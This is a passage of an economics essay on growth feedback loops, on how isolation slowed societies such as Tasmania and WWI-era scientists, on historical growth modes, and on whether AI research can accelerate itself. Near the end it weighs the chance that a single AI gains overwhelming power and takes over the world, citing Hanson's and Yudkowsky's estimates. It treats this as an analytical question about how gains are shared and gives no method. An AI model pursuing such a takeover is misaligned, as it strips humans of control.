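Each sector has to help the other. When each sector's self-feedback is below one, two sectors accelerate together only if the product of their cross-feedbacks exceeds the product of their self-feedbacks' shortfalls from one. In the example, the cross-feedbacks are 0.5 each, with a product of 0.25, and the shortfalls are 0.4 each, with a product of 0.16. If computers helped materials with a strength of 0.9 but materials helped computers with a strength of only 0.1, the cross-feedbacks would still add up to 1, but their product would be 0.09. The eigenvalue would then be 0.9, and both sectors would eventually slow down. Cunningham and colleagues likewise measure a feedback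 loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities along it, so a loop of three links with strengths of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a strength of only 0.08. For the same reason, Hanson's UberTool needed strong aid at every step of its cycle.

Revenue can also create a feedback loop. Suppose a firm has a self-feedback of 0.6, and each 1% improvement in its technology raises its revenue and research budget by 1%. If the larger budget produces 0.5% more discoveries, the total feedback is again 1.1. A firm that stops selling its products to keep them secret loses the 0.5 from this economic feedback. Davidson and colleagues include both economic and technological feedback in their condition, and in their simulation of AI the two together are strong enough for explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economics of automating essentially all work, conclude that machines able to make more machines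 would raise growth dramatically, but that automating research might not transform the economy on its own. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* similarly treats acceleration as more likely when software, chip design and chip production improve together than when any one of them improves alone.

Nobody has measured the 0.6 and the 0.5, and it is easy to get such numbers wrong by counting the same help twice. If we divide one sector with a self-feedback of 1.1 into two halves on paper, each half has a self-feedback of 0.55 and a cross-feedback of 0.55, but the sector itself hasn't changed. Similarly, a hundred laboratories that all publish the same discovery don't help a reader a hundred times as much as one. The example also assumes that a sector can always make some progress with the help it already has. If engines eventually can't improve without better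 steel, isolation does more harm than the table shows.

### When isolation would not stop the acceleration

Suppose the two sectors grow together for 50 years and then lose contact. Computers still have the materials that existed in year 50, so their growth doesn't drop immediately, unlike that of the group that lost nine tenths of its researchers. It starts at 20% and declines as computers improve while their materials stay the same. After 12.5 years it is down to 10%, but by then computers are almost six times better. The split might matter little to a sector that needs only a few more doublings to reach its goal.

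Isolation stops a sector's acceleration only if the sector relied on others to raise its feedback above one. If computers have a self-feedback of 1.2 and the rest of the matrix is unchanged, the eigenvalue of the joined network is about 1.48. When the sectors are separated, materials slow down as before, but computers keep a power of 1.2 and go on accelerating.

Isolation slows even a computer sector that can accelerate on its own. If growth starts at 10% a year, computer technology in the equation reaches infinity in about 50 years when it improves alone, but in about 20 years when materials improve too. If rivals elsewhere start with equally good computers and keep improving their materials, the isolated sector falls behind them even as its own growth accelerates.

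A project can also do its own research in more than one sector. If it covers both computers and materials, it keeps the whole matrix and the eigenvalue of 1.1. A small group that contains every part of the loop can accelerate, while a much larger group that lacks one essential part may fizzle out. This seriously weakens the idea that a project has to be large, though a real supply chain has many earlier sectors and a small group would struggle to include them all.

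Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition for separate organisations. He compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder research has become. Several AI developers can each be below the threshold while the network they form by sharing improvements is above it. He adds that the network can fall back below the threshold as research gets harder. In the two-sector example, this would happen if each sector's self-feedback dropped from 0.6 to 0.45, reducing the total to 0.95.

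In Burtsev's basic model, extra research effort speeds up progress but doesn't move a system across the threshold. The delay before an improvement leads to better research also limits the speed. With a total of 1.1 and a delay of one year, an extra improvement can grow by at most 10% a year, however much effort goes into research.

Size still affects how soon growth speeds up. Suppose an isolated project does research in both sectors and starts with the same technology as the rest of the world, but has a tenth of the researchers and makes a tenth as many discoveries. Its eigenvalue is 1.1, the same as the rest of the world's, but its growth starts at 1% a year instead of 10%. By year 100, when the rest of the world's technology reaches infinity in the equation, the project's growth has risen to 1.1% a year.

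## What happened when societies were cut off or joined together

The growth models predict that a group which stops receiving other people's ideas will fall behind, but they differ on how far and for how long. Although nobody can test this by experimenting on whole societies, rising seas, wars and governments have created rough equivalents, and researchers have tried small experiments in the laboratory. The results are mixed, and several of the best known are disputed.

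### Peoples separated by rising seas

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. Kremer treats this as a natural experiment, a chance event that divides people into groups as a scientist might. By his account, contact almost ended between five regions: the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania, and nearby Flinders Island. One Tasmanian society then lived in isolation for 10,000 years, the longest on record according to Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*.

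If the regions started with similar technology and equally dense populations, the largest region should have advanced fastest because it had the most potential inventors. Kremer compares them in 1500, just after Columbus had reconnected the two largest. The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and elaborate calendars, followed by mainland Australia, whose people hunted and gathered. The Tasmanians lacked even some mainland tools, such as the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

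Kremer also used his equation for population growth to predict each region's population density in 1500. He started every region at 0.031 people per square kilometre and chose the strength of the population effect so that the prediction for the Old World matched its actual density.

| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² in 1500, estimated | People per km² in 1500, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
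| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The equation correctly predicts that people lived about equally densely in mainland Australia and Tasmania, even though the mainland has over 100 times as much land. We'd expect this if both populations were too small to make much progress. In the calculation, Tasmania starts with about 2,000 people, and its population grows by less than 0.1% in 11,500 years.

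Kremer's model predicts less than a sixth of the estimated population density in the Americas. It also requires population to affect growth about six times as strongly as he estimated from world population. He suggests several reasons for these errors. For example, the prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2 if the world had 10 million people in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million, and if Africa south of the Sahara counts as a separate region. The more adjustments of this kind we allow, the less we can learn from the numbers, so the ranking is better evidence.

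Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four regions still inhabited in 1500 would have only a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in order of land area, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. I put less weight on these odds than he does.

They treat each region's technology as a random draw, but large regions differ from small ones in more than population. Eurasia also had more wild plants and animals worth domesticating, which could have produced the same ranking without any exchange of ideas.

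The sea separated Britain from the rest of Europe around 5500 BC, and Britain fell behind. Immigrants from the continent brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. The British did not have to reinvent either, so the harm from their isolation was mostly delay.

### Skills that a small island might lose

Isolated people may also lose technology they already have. The ancestors of the Tasmanians made pointed bone tools, but the Tasmanians whom Europeans met did not. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that the island had too few people to keep up difficult skills.

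In Henrich's model, every learner copies the most skilled member of the older generation. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or talent. A large population probably contains at least one learner who matches the old master, and the next generation can copy that person. In a small population, even the best learner usually falls short, so the skill declines from one generation to the next. The change in average skill per generation is

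$$\Delta \bar{z} = \beta(\ln N + 0.58) - \alpha$$

where $N$ is the number of people who learn from one another, $\alpha$ is how much skill a typical learner loses in copying, and $\beta$ is how widely learners' results vary. Setting the change to zero gives the smallest population that can maintain the skill:

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.58}$$

Maintaining a skill takes about 1,700 people if $\alpha$ is 8 times $\beta$, and about 4,500 if $\alpha$ is 9 times $\beta$. An island of 4,000 people would therefore keep the first skill and gradually lose the second, although the second is only slightly harder to copy.

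Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its account of Tasmania. The model depends on everyone learning from the best person available. In simulations where children learn only from a parent of the same sex, population size has no effect on skill, and studies of small societies suggest that learning from parents is most common. People can also practise more to make up for the loss of a gifted teacher. A shrinking group that gets worse at fishing with nets might accept a smaller catch, since it has fewer people to feed, or trade with its neighbours, instead of switching to simple hand lines.

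Bone points are the only type of artefact that the Tasmanians are known to have given up. They were fairly easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which are all harder to make. The timing also fits poorly with Henrich's theory, because the Tasmanians probably stopped making bone points about 4,000 years ago, at least 6,000 years after the island's isolation began. Kremer notes that they probably invented a crude boat around the time they stopped making the points.

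This criticism is convincing about the bone points. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that isolated people gain new technology more slowly, because the Tasmanians could have kept every skill they had and still never received the spear-thrower.

### Tool kits and the number of people

*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, 2010) compares the number of kinds of fishing and foraging tools used by ten Pacific island societies. Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula, in what is now Vanuatu, had 1,100 people and 13 kinds. At that rate, a society with a tenth as many people has about half as many kinds of tool. Contact with other islands also seems to have helped. Four of the five societies in frequent contact with others had more kinds of tool than expected for their population, and four of the five with little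 contact had fewer.

Ten societies is a very small sample, and Hawaii strongly influences the result. There are also big exceptions. The Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and 19 kinds of tool, whereas Yap had fewer than 5,000 people and 43 kinds.

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports a similar pattern in 40 small farming and herding groups. Differences in population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the number of tool parts. The relationship remained when the researchers allowed for the risk that food supplies would fail.

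Most studies of hunter-gatherers do not support an effect of population. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population against at least one other explanation, and only the two just described support an effect of population. In four of the other six, only environmental risk predicted how complex people's tools were. A later review, *Expanding the causal menu*, also reports that risk predicts hunter-gatherers' tool kits better than population density does. This may be because hunters need more specialised equipment in harsh places, where one failed hunt can be fatal.

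The evidence is less one-sided than a count of two against six suggests. A small study can easily miss a real effect, and a group's own population may be the wrong thing to measure. A band of 300 people that regularly meets a dozen other bands can learn from several thousand people, but a researcher who counts only its members will treat it as tiny. This problem is smaller in studies of remote islands.

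Vaesen and colleagues have another explanation for the two positive results, which is that larger societies have more specialists. A full-time blacksmith can learn much harder techniques than someone who also has to fish, farm and build houses. This explanation would weaken the case for Henrich's model, in which a big population matters because it contains more gifted learners, and support Hanson's argument that people get rich by dividing up the work. Under either explanation, isolation would limit a society's technology.

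### Japan's opening and the wartime split in science

Japan is the best-known case of a large country that chose isolation. Its government allowed very little foreign trade for more than two centuries, until treaties with Western powers opened its ports in 1859. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (2005), Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown asked how much richer the Japanese would have been in 1851–1853 if they could have traded freely.

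Bernhofen and Brown valued Japan's later imports and exports at the prices people paid before Japan opened to trade. If Japan exports silk that was worth $100 at the old prices and receives cloth and sugar that would have cost $180, it gains at most $80. The gain is probably smaller, because people buy more cloth and sugar when they become cheap and would not have paid the old price for all of it. Bernhofen and Brown concluded that trade would have raised Japan's income by at most 8 or 9%.

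This is surprisingly little for a country that had been almost closed for so long. Part of the reason may be that Japan had over 30 million people, enough for an extensive division of labour. But the figure covers only the gain from exchanging goods, with Japanese technology unchanged. It leaves out steam engines, railways and everything else that Japan learned from abroad after 1859, which probably mattered far more. The study is therefore good evidence that a large society can do without foreign goods at moderate cost, but it doesn't measure the effect of losing access to foreign ideas.

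The First World War is the best natural experiment on what happens when the flow of ideas is cut off. In 1914, scientists in the Allied countries largely lost contact with those in the Central Powers, which were led by Germany, and the Allies kept up a boycott of Central Powers scientists for years after the fighting ended. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018) compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own country.

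After 1914, scientists who had relied on foreign research fell behind the others. They published fewer papers in top journals, produced less work that earned Nobel prize nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the best 1% of research as for those who had relied on the best 3%, which suggests that a few outstanding papers matter more than a large number of good ones.

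The comparison removes the effects of anything that hit all scientists equally, such as a general shortage of paper. It can't fully remove the effects of things that hit some fields harder than others. For example, if governments put more chemists than mathematicians to work on weapons, and chemists also relied more on foreign research, the weapons work would explain some of the decline. Still, this is the most direct evidence we have that researchers produce less when they lose access to other people's discoveries. Losing recent foreign work was enough to reduce these scientists' output, even though they kept their own training, colleagues and libraries.

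### Capping the size of American cities

People can also exchange less because they live further apart. Economists have long suspected that big cities speed up growth by bringing inventors together. In 2010, the largest tenth of US metropolitan areas had 47% of the country's people and produced 65% of its patents. *Are Big Cities Important for Economic Growth?* (Turner and Weil, 2025) calculates how much poorer the United States would have been in 2010 if cities had been limited to a million people since 1900.

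Turner and Weil considered two losses. The first is that people produce less in smaller cities. They assume that output per person falls by about 0.04% for every 1% reduction in a city's population, in line with most earlier estimates. Replacing a city of eight million with eight cities of one million would then reduce output per person by about 8%. The loss for the whole country is 6%, because many Americans already live in smaller places.

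The second loss is that inventors produce fewer patents. With an elasticity of 0.06, the cap reduces patents by about 7% in the 2000s, and by less in earlier decades, when cities were smaller. But technology in 2010 is only 2% lower because, as in Jones's growth model, a country that has made fewer discoveries has easier ones left to make. Turner and Weil use a power of about minus 2.1 in the growth equation. The long-run level of technology then varies with research effort to the power $1/3.1$, so a 7% cut in research lowers it by about 2.3%.

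Together, the two losses make output 8% lower in 2010. Average growth in output per person since 1900 falls from 1.66% to 1.58% a year. Here is how the result changes with other assumptions:

| Assumptions | Output in 2010 compared with its actual level |
|---|---|
| Turner and Weil's preferred values | 8% lower |
| The same, but with ideas no harder to find as technology advances | 13% lower |
| City size matters about three times as much for both output and patents | 22% lower |

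Duranton and Puga (2020) use a different model in *Urban Growth and its Aggregate Implications* and find much larger effects. A milder cap of five million people per city lowers output per person by about 25%, but consumption by only 8%, because people save on housing and commuting. If city populations had stopped growing in 1950, income growth would have dropped from 2.1% a year to 0.8%.

Much of the disagreement seems to be about where the displaced people go. Turner and Weil assume these people move to new cities that are as good as the old ones apart from their size. In Duranton and Puga's model, some places are naturally more productive than others, so people kept out of the best cities end up somewhere worse. Turner and Weil admit that good sites may be limited, but reply that growth would then depend on good locations rather than on big cities as such.

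Both results are calculations, not experiments, and neither describes isolation, because an inventor in a city of a million people can still read every patent, buy any tool and telephone a colleague in another city. Turner and Weil's result suggests that a country can spread its researchers out with modest losses as long as they stay in touch.

### When some separation helped

Separation can be useful when it protects people from competition while they learn. During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain led the world in mechanised cotton spinning, and French spinners struggled to compete with its cheap yarn. The wartime blockade made British goods harder to get, but much more so in some parts of the French Empire than in others, because smugglers had to take new routes. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Réka Juhász (2018) used these differences to test whether protection helped the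 French industry.

During the Napoleonic Wars, regions better protected from British trade expanded mechanised spinning more than regions that remained exposed. They still had more mechanised spinning decades later, and their industry produced more per person until the second half of the nineteenth century.

The blockade mainly kept out yarn. The French were already using spinning machines based on British inventions, so they had the key ideas before the separation began. Juhász compares regions within the French Empire, so we can't infer from her results whether the Empire as a whole gained. People paid more for cotton during the blockade, and some of the growth in protected regions might otherwise have happened elsewhere. The case supports temporary protection for followers copying a known technology, but it provides little evidence about a leader who has nobody to copy.

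A second possible benefit is variety. If everyone can see what everyone else is doing, they may all settle on the same promising approach and neglect the others. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested this with 144 students who played a computer game in groups of six. The players combined three ingredients at a time to make a remedy for a virtual virus. Good combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths. After the third step on either path, further progress required ingredients from both.

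In half of the groups, all six players saw one another's results after each of the 72 rounds. The other groups were split into three pairs. For the first 36 rounds, each player in these groups saw only their partner's results. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three rounds.

| Result | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Completed three steps of path A | 50% | 92% |
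| Completed three steps of path B | 33% | 67% |
| Completed three steps of both | 0% | 58% |

The fully connected groups were ahead early on because any discovery spread at once. They found their best remedy after 35 rounds on average and then stopped improving, because they had little reason to try the other path, which looked worse at first. The separated pairs often took different paths and could combine their discoveries when they met. With 12 groups of each kind, seven successes against none would occur by chance only about once in 400 experiments.

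But the researchers designed the game so that success required two different lines of work, and players could perfectly copy any discovery they saw. Derex and Boyd point out that small isolated groups outside the laboratory would lose more knowledge and invent more slowly, and they expect an intermediate amount of contact to be best. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) likewise concludes that knowledge accumulates fastest at intermediate levels of fragmentation.

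Other work suggests that a large population and partial separation can help at the same time. In the simulations in *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, fully connected networks took 65% longer to combine two lines of discovery than a partly connected network of the same size. Larger networks took about 40% less time than smaller ones with the same structure. Seeing more examples can also hinder improvement. In the paper plane experiment in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, planes flew further over successive generations when each participant learned from one earlier participant, but not when they learned from two or four. The researchers suspect that the extra planes overloaded participants' memory.

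These findings qualify the idea that more exchange is always better, but they don't favour a project that isolates itself from everyone. In Derex and Boyd's game, the pairs benefited from separation because they later met, and the whole group of six shared the advantage. Pairs that never met would have got stuck at the third step like everyone else. A world in which several laboratories work separately and publish occasionally might progress faster than one in which they all work together, without any one laboratory leaving the others behind.

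### Levels, growth rates and machines

Most of these studies concern levels of income or technology rather than growth rates. Bernhofen and Brown estimate a one-off gain in income, and the studies of tool kits compare what people had at a single moment. Turner and Weil report a lower growth rate, but with their preferred values this mostly reflects a move to a lower level over 110 years. If the cap stayed in place and cities stopped changing, growth would eventually return to its old rate.

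Kremer's comparison comes closer to measuring growth, because regions that started with similar technology can differ in 1500 only if they advanced at different average rates. Iaria and his co-authors measure how much new science people produced each year, which is closely related to the growth rate of knowledge. Their data can't show whether the slowdown would have been permanent. The split in science lasted much less than 50 years, and in the earlier example of a group with a tenth of the world's researchers, Romer's and Jones's models gave almost the same results for the first 50 years. Duranton and Puga find a large effect on growth, but it comes from their model, not from observing a country whose cities stopped growing.

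None of this evidence is about a machine that improves its own design. The brains of the Tasmanians, the French spinners and the scientists of 1914 stayed the same however much their tools or knowledge improved. This is the fixed level that Yudkowsky described.

An isolated self-improving machine might not lose skills the way an isolated society can, because software can copy itself exactly. In Henrich's formula, the loss from copying is then zero, and even a single program could preserve a skill indefinitely. But exact copying only protects skills the machine already has. The scientists who lost contact with foreign research in 1914 produced less even though they hadn't forgotten anything.

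## Past accelerations of world growth and how widely they were shared

Isolated societies show how slowly a group can progress when it is cut off, but we have to look at the whole world to learn how suddenly growth can speed up. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas its earliest doublings took many thousands of years. People who expect AI to transform the economy often cite this history, but they disagree about whether growth sped up gradually or in a few jumps. World growth can also speed up without one group pulling far ahead of the rest.

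### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted curves to two million years of world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. (The figures here come from his May 2000 revision; he kept revising the paper until that December.) Most of his 54 data points come from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who derived ancient output from population estimates. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson had only two population estimates, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC.

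Hanson describes this history as a sequence of growth modes, long periods in which output doubles at a roughly constant pace.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Speed compared with the previous mode | Growth in output it caused | Became the larger part of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – | 480 times | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 250 times faster | 190 times | about 4900 BC |
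| Industry | 6.3 years | 140 times faster | over 590 times | 2020 |

The last row looks odd, because world output was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He explains this by treating the change from farming to industry as slow and still unfinished. If $x$ is the output of the old mode and $y$ that of the new one, he combines them as

$$C = \left(x^{a} + y^{a}\right)^{1/a}$$

With $a$ equal to 1, we add the two. If $a$ is higher, the modes replace each other and the change is sharp, while if $a$ is near zero, they support each other and the change is gradual. Hanson's estimates are 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which gained workers as farms became more productive. With these values, growth takes about 430 years to go from 10% to 90% of the way to the industrial rate.

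Hanson estimates that world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks if the next mode were faster than industry by as much as earlier modes were faster than their predecessors. (He includes the step from the growth of animal brains to hunting.) According to the final version of the paper, Hanson (2000), the data "weakly suggests" that a mode with a doubling time measured in days might appear within a century.

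The estimate is weak because it rests on three ratios and depends heavily on the choice of curve. A plain sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, and gives a next doubling time between 18 days and four years. Hanson had put it between one month and four years in a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*.

The plain sum has also forecast better than Hanson's preferred curve, which is the source of the two-week figure. Using only data up to 1900, the plain sum predicts that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and Hanson's curve predicts 22-fold. The actual figure was 37-fold. For 2000 to 2019, after Hanson wrote, the plain sum implies 2.4-fold growth and his curve implies 2.7-fold. Output doubled by the usual measure, or grew about 2.3-fold if we continue an adjustment in Hanson's data for new kinds of goods, which DeLong (1998)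 himself calls somewhat arbitrary.

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, which the two later reprinted, Hanson estimated a 25–50% chance that the series of growth accelerations would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could extend such a curve past a change in its causes.

### How a small sector comes to dominate a total

Hanson suggests that a new growth mode exists inside the old economy long before it shows up in total output. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he describes farming as starting with a few of the world's four million people. For industry, one possible early sign is the growth of scientific publishing. The number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double.

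Suppose an old sector produces 1,000 units and grows at 1% a year, while a new sector produces 1 unit and grows at 10%.

| Year | Old sector | New sector | New sector's share | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 40 | 1,489 | 45 | 3% | 1.3% |
| 60 | 1,817 | 304 | 14% | 2.3% |
| 80 | 2,217 | 2,048 | 48% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 2,705 | 13,781 | 84% | 8.5% |
| 120 | 3,300 | 92,709 | 97% | 9.7% |

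An economist who saw only the total would notice little change for 40 years. Over the next 60 years, the total's growth rate rises from 1.3% to 8.5%. Neither sector accelerates, so the total's growth can accelerate even if no part of it improves itself at an increasing rate.

Hanson notes that most fast-growing activities never come to dominate the economy, because its size eventually limits them. A firm that makes umbrellas can double its sales every year only until everyone has an umbrella. A new growth mode has to change the economy enough to escape such limits. Hanson's simplest explanation for why new modes didn't arise sooner is that each may need an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology.

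### Smooth acceleration

The same history also looks like one continuous acceleration. David Roodman, a researcher then at Open Philanthropy, modelled it this way in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). (A version posted in May 2026 still uses data that end in 2019.) Leaving out random shocks and a constant, his equation is

$$\text{growth rate} = s\,y^{B}$$

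where $y$ is world output, $s$ sets the overall pace, and $B$ measures how strongly growth depends on size. This is the basic growth equation with a power of $1+B$, applied to output instead of technology. Roodman estimates that $B$ is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Output rose about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BC and 2019, which would raise the growth rate about 370-fold. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, working from DeLong's data, finds a similar relationship, with a $B$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.75.

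The random shocks in Roodman's model affect later growth. If an epidemic kills the person who would have invented the wheel, everything that depends on the wheel arrives later. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his less technical account, shows twenty simulated histories that start from the conditions of 10,000 BC. Growth takes off before 3000 BC in one of them and still hasn't taken off by AD 5000 in some others.

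Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. But the fitted model also predicts that output will become infinite, most likely within 16 years of 2047. Its curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would require the economy to grow by about 11% a year from 2019, three times as fast as it did between 2000 and 2019. Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, but he concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries make it look and could explode or collapse.

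Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to one date and then predicting output at the next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, and all four figures since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. If the model were correct, there would be about a 1% chance of three results in a row above the 90th percentile anywhere among his 14 tests. Smooth acceleration with ordinary good and bad luck therefore doesn't account for the Industrial Revolution or the recent slowdown.

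World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Growth in total output has slowed less, partly because countries such as China have been catching up with richer ones. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. He thinks economists have trouble explaining why growth would be steady at all, since the usual models produce steady growth by assuming that some input grows at a constant rate. Charles Jones proposed population as that input, but Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. The steady growth of the past two centuries could be a temporary departure from a longer acceleration.

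That is possible, but a more specific explanation for the slowdown is that higher output no longer leads to more people. AI Impacts says it is unclear whether past growth depended on the size of the economy or of the population, and that a large slowdown would be likely if it depended on population. Machines that could do people's work might restore the lost feedback. Unless something does, Roodman's date of 2047 does not apply to today's economy.

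Hanson and Roodman describe the past differently but end up with similarly strange futures. If Hanson's two-week mode lasted for eight doublings, about as many as farming did, and then gave way to a mode 150 times faster, the economy would be doubling every couple of hours within four months. Hanson expects growth to reach physical limits within, at most, a few decades of the next transition.

### How much the early data can support

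In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that the figures are too poor to show a smooth acceleration. He examined the claim, which Kremer made famous, that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. The more reliable archaeological data he looked at were, if anything, slightly at odds with the claim. He accepts that growth increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a one-off change explains this at least as well as a smooth acceleration does.

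The evidence that population growth accelerated before 1500 is fragile. Common estimates put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and about 425 million in 1500, which implies that average growth rose from 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.061% afterwards. But ancient populations are so uncertain that the AD 1 figure could have been 255 million, one and a half times the usual estimate, in which case growth would have fallen from 0.042% to 0.034%.

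Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 may be useless, but he didn't think this favoured a few sudden jumps, because a model with three separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust and ought to fit better whether or not it is true. He also thought the model fits badly after 1500, when the data are best. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries needn't follow a neat curve, and that even the figures for 1500 to 1800 are partly guesswork.

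Garfinkel's criticism is at least as damaging to Hanson's account, because the hunting mode depends on even weaker data than Kremer's ancient population figures. We can still be fairly confident that world growth rose a great deal between about 1700 and 1950. This one well-documented acceleration shows that growth rates can change dramatically, but we can't predict from it when they will change again or by how much.

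### Who gained from farming and industry

Hanson uses examples from history to illustrate his list of factors that make competitors unequal, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. In the most extreme example, one form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth. Farming and industry produced much less unequal results, which Hanson attributes mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people shared more standards.

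The rise of humans was also very unequal. Other human species died out, and chimpanzees could not copy language or cooking by watching us. Farming is a less convincing example of information leaking between groups. Several regions developed it independently, so no one group owned it, but it often spread because farmers moved in and took hunters' land, as in Britain. The hunters' descendants did not necessarily share in the gains.

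The Industrial Revolution is a better test because Britain tried to keep its technology from spreading. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843. Neither measure worked for long. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and left for America in 1789. Within two years he was spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island.

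The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated what happened to output, in 1990 dollars:

| Country | Share of world output, 1820 | Share, 1870 | Share, 1913 | Output per person, 1820 | Output per person, 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5% | 9% | 8% | $1,700 | $4,900 |
| United States | 2% | 9% | 19% | $1,300 | $5,300 |
| Japan | 3% | 2% | 3% | $670 | $1,400 |
| India | 16% | 12% | 7.5% | $530 | $670 |
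| China | 33% | 17% | 9% | $600 | $550 |

Hanson is right that the leading country did not capture all the gains. Britain's share of world output never rose far above 9%, and by 1913 Americans were richer than the British. But Britain's income per person grew from about three times China's to about nine times. British machine designs were not secret from China or India by 1913, so leaked knowledge alone was not enough for a country to catch up. It also needed capital, schools, a government that supported industry and, in India's case, control over its own policies.

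Britain also gained more than its output shows. By 1913 it had under 3% of the world's people but ruled almost a quarter of them. A modest lead in production can bring a much larger lead in power, especially over people who haven't industrialised.

Leaks may not be the main reason Britain's lead stayed modest. Hanson also lists interdependence, meaning that a winner's suppliers gain too. British mills bought their cotton abroad and sold much of their cloth there, so their growth enriched American planters and merchants. With only one Industrial Revolution to study, we can't separate the effects of this trade from those of copying.

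The faster the leader grows, the further behind a given delay leaves a follower. German output per person reached Britain's 1870 level about 35 years later. British output per person was growing at only about 1% a year, so by then it was about 1.4 times Germany's. If output doubled every two weeks, a follower would have to copy the leader within about a week to stay that close.

### From the world economy to a single project

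Hanson distinguishes faster world growth from a local takeoff. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he forecasts that the next transition would take a few years at most and lead to an economy that doubles every week to a month. He treats the fear that one AI in a basement might take over the world as a separate question about how unequally the gains would be shared.

We can't answer that question from world output, because it is a sum. In the earlier example, the new sector could be a single firm or a million farms, and the total would be the same in every year. To learn about projects, we have to look at who gained during the transitions, and the winners were large groups. Even Richard Arkwright, whose spinning machinery started the factory system, did not keep exclusive control of it. A court cancelled one of his main patents in 1785, which let his rivals use his methods for free. He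 died with a fortune of about half a million pounds, well under 1% of Britain's yearly income.

But farming and industry, two transitions without a single winner, are weak evidence about a third. In the exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson puts the chance of one AI suddenly going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and guesses that Yudkowsky would put it above 10%. If each transition had a 1% chance of producing a single winner, neither farming nor industry would produce one 98% of the time. With a 10% chance, that would still happen 81% of the time, so the history of these two transitions gives us very little reason to prefer Hanson's number to Yudkowsky's. If we also count the origin of life and the rise of humans, a single lineage won in two cases out of four. Whether those two belong in the count depends on whether rival AI systems would be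 able to copy one another, as cotton mills could, or would be as different as humans and chimpanzees.

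## Whether AI research can speed itself up

Nobody had built a self-improving AI when Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about one. AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and choose between research ideas, so people can begin to measure how strongly AI progress speeds up further progress. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that this feedback was a little over half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires. Two months later, an independent review found that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as before. Both findings could be right, because AI can make research much faster even if each round of feedback adds less than the last.

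### The core feedback loop

Better algorithms let a company train a more capable model on the same computers. The more capable model gets more research done, and that research produces better algorithms.

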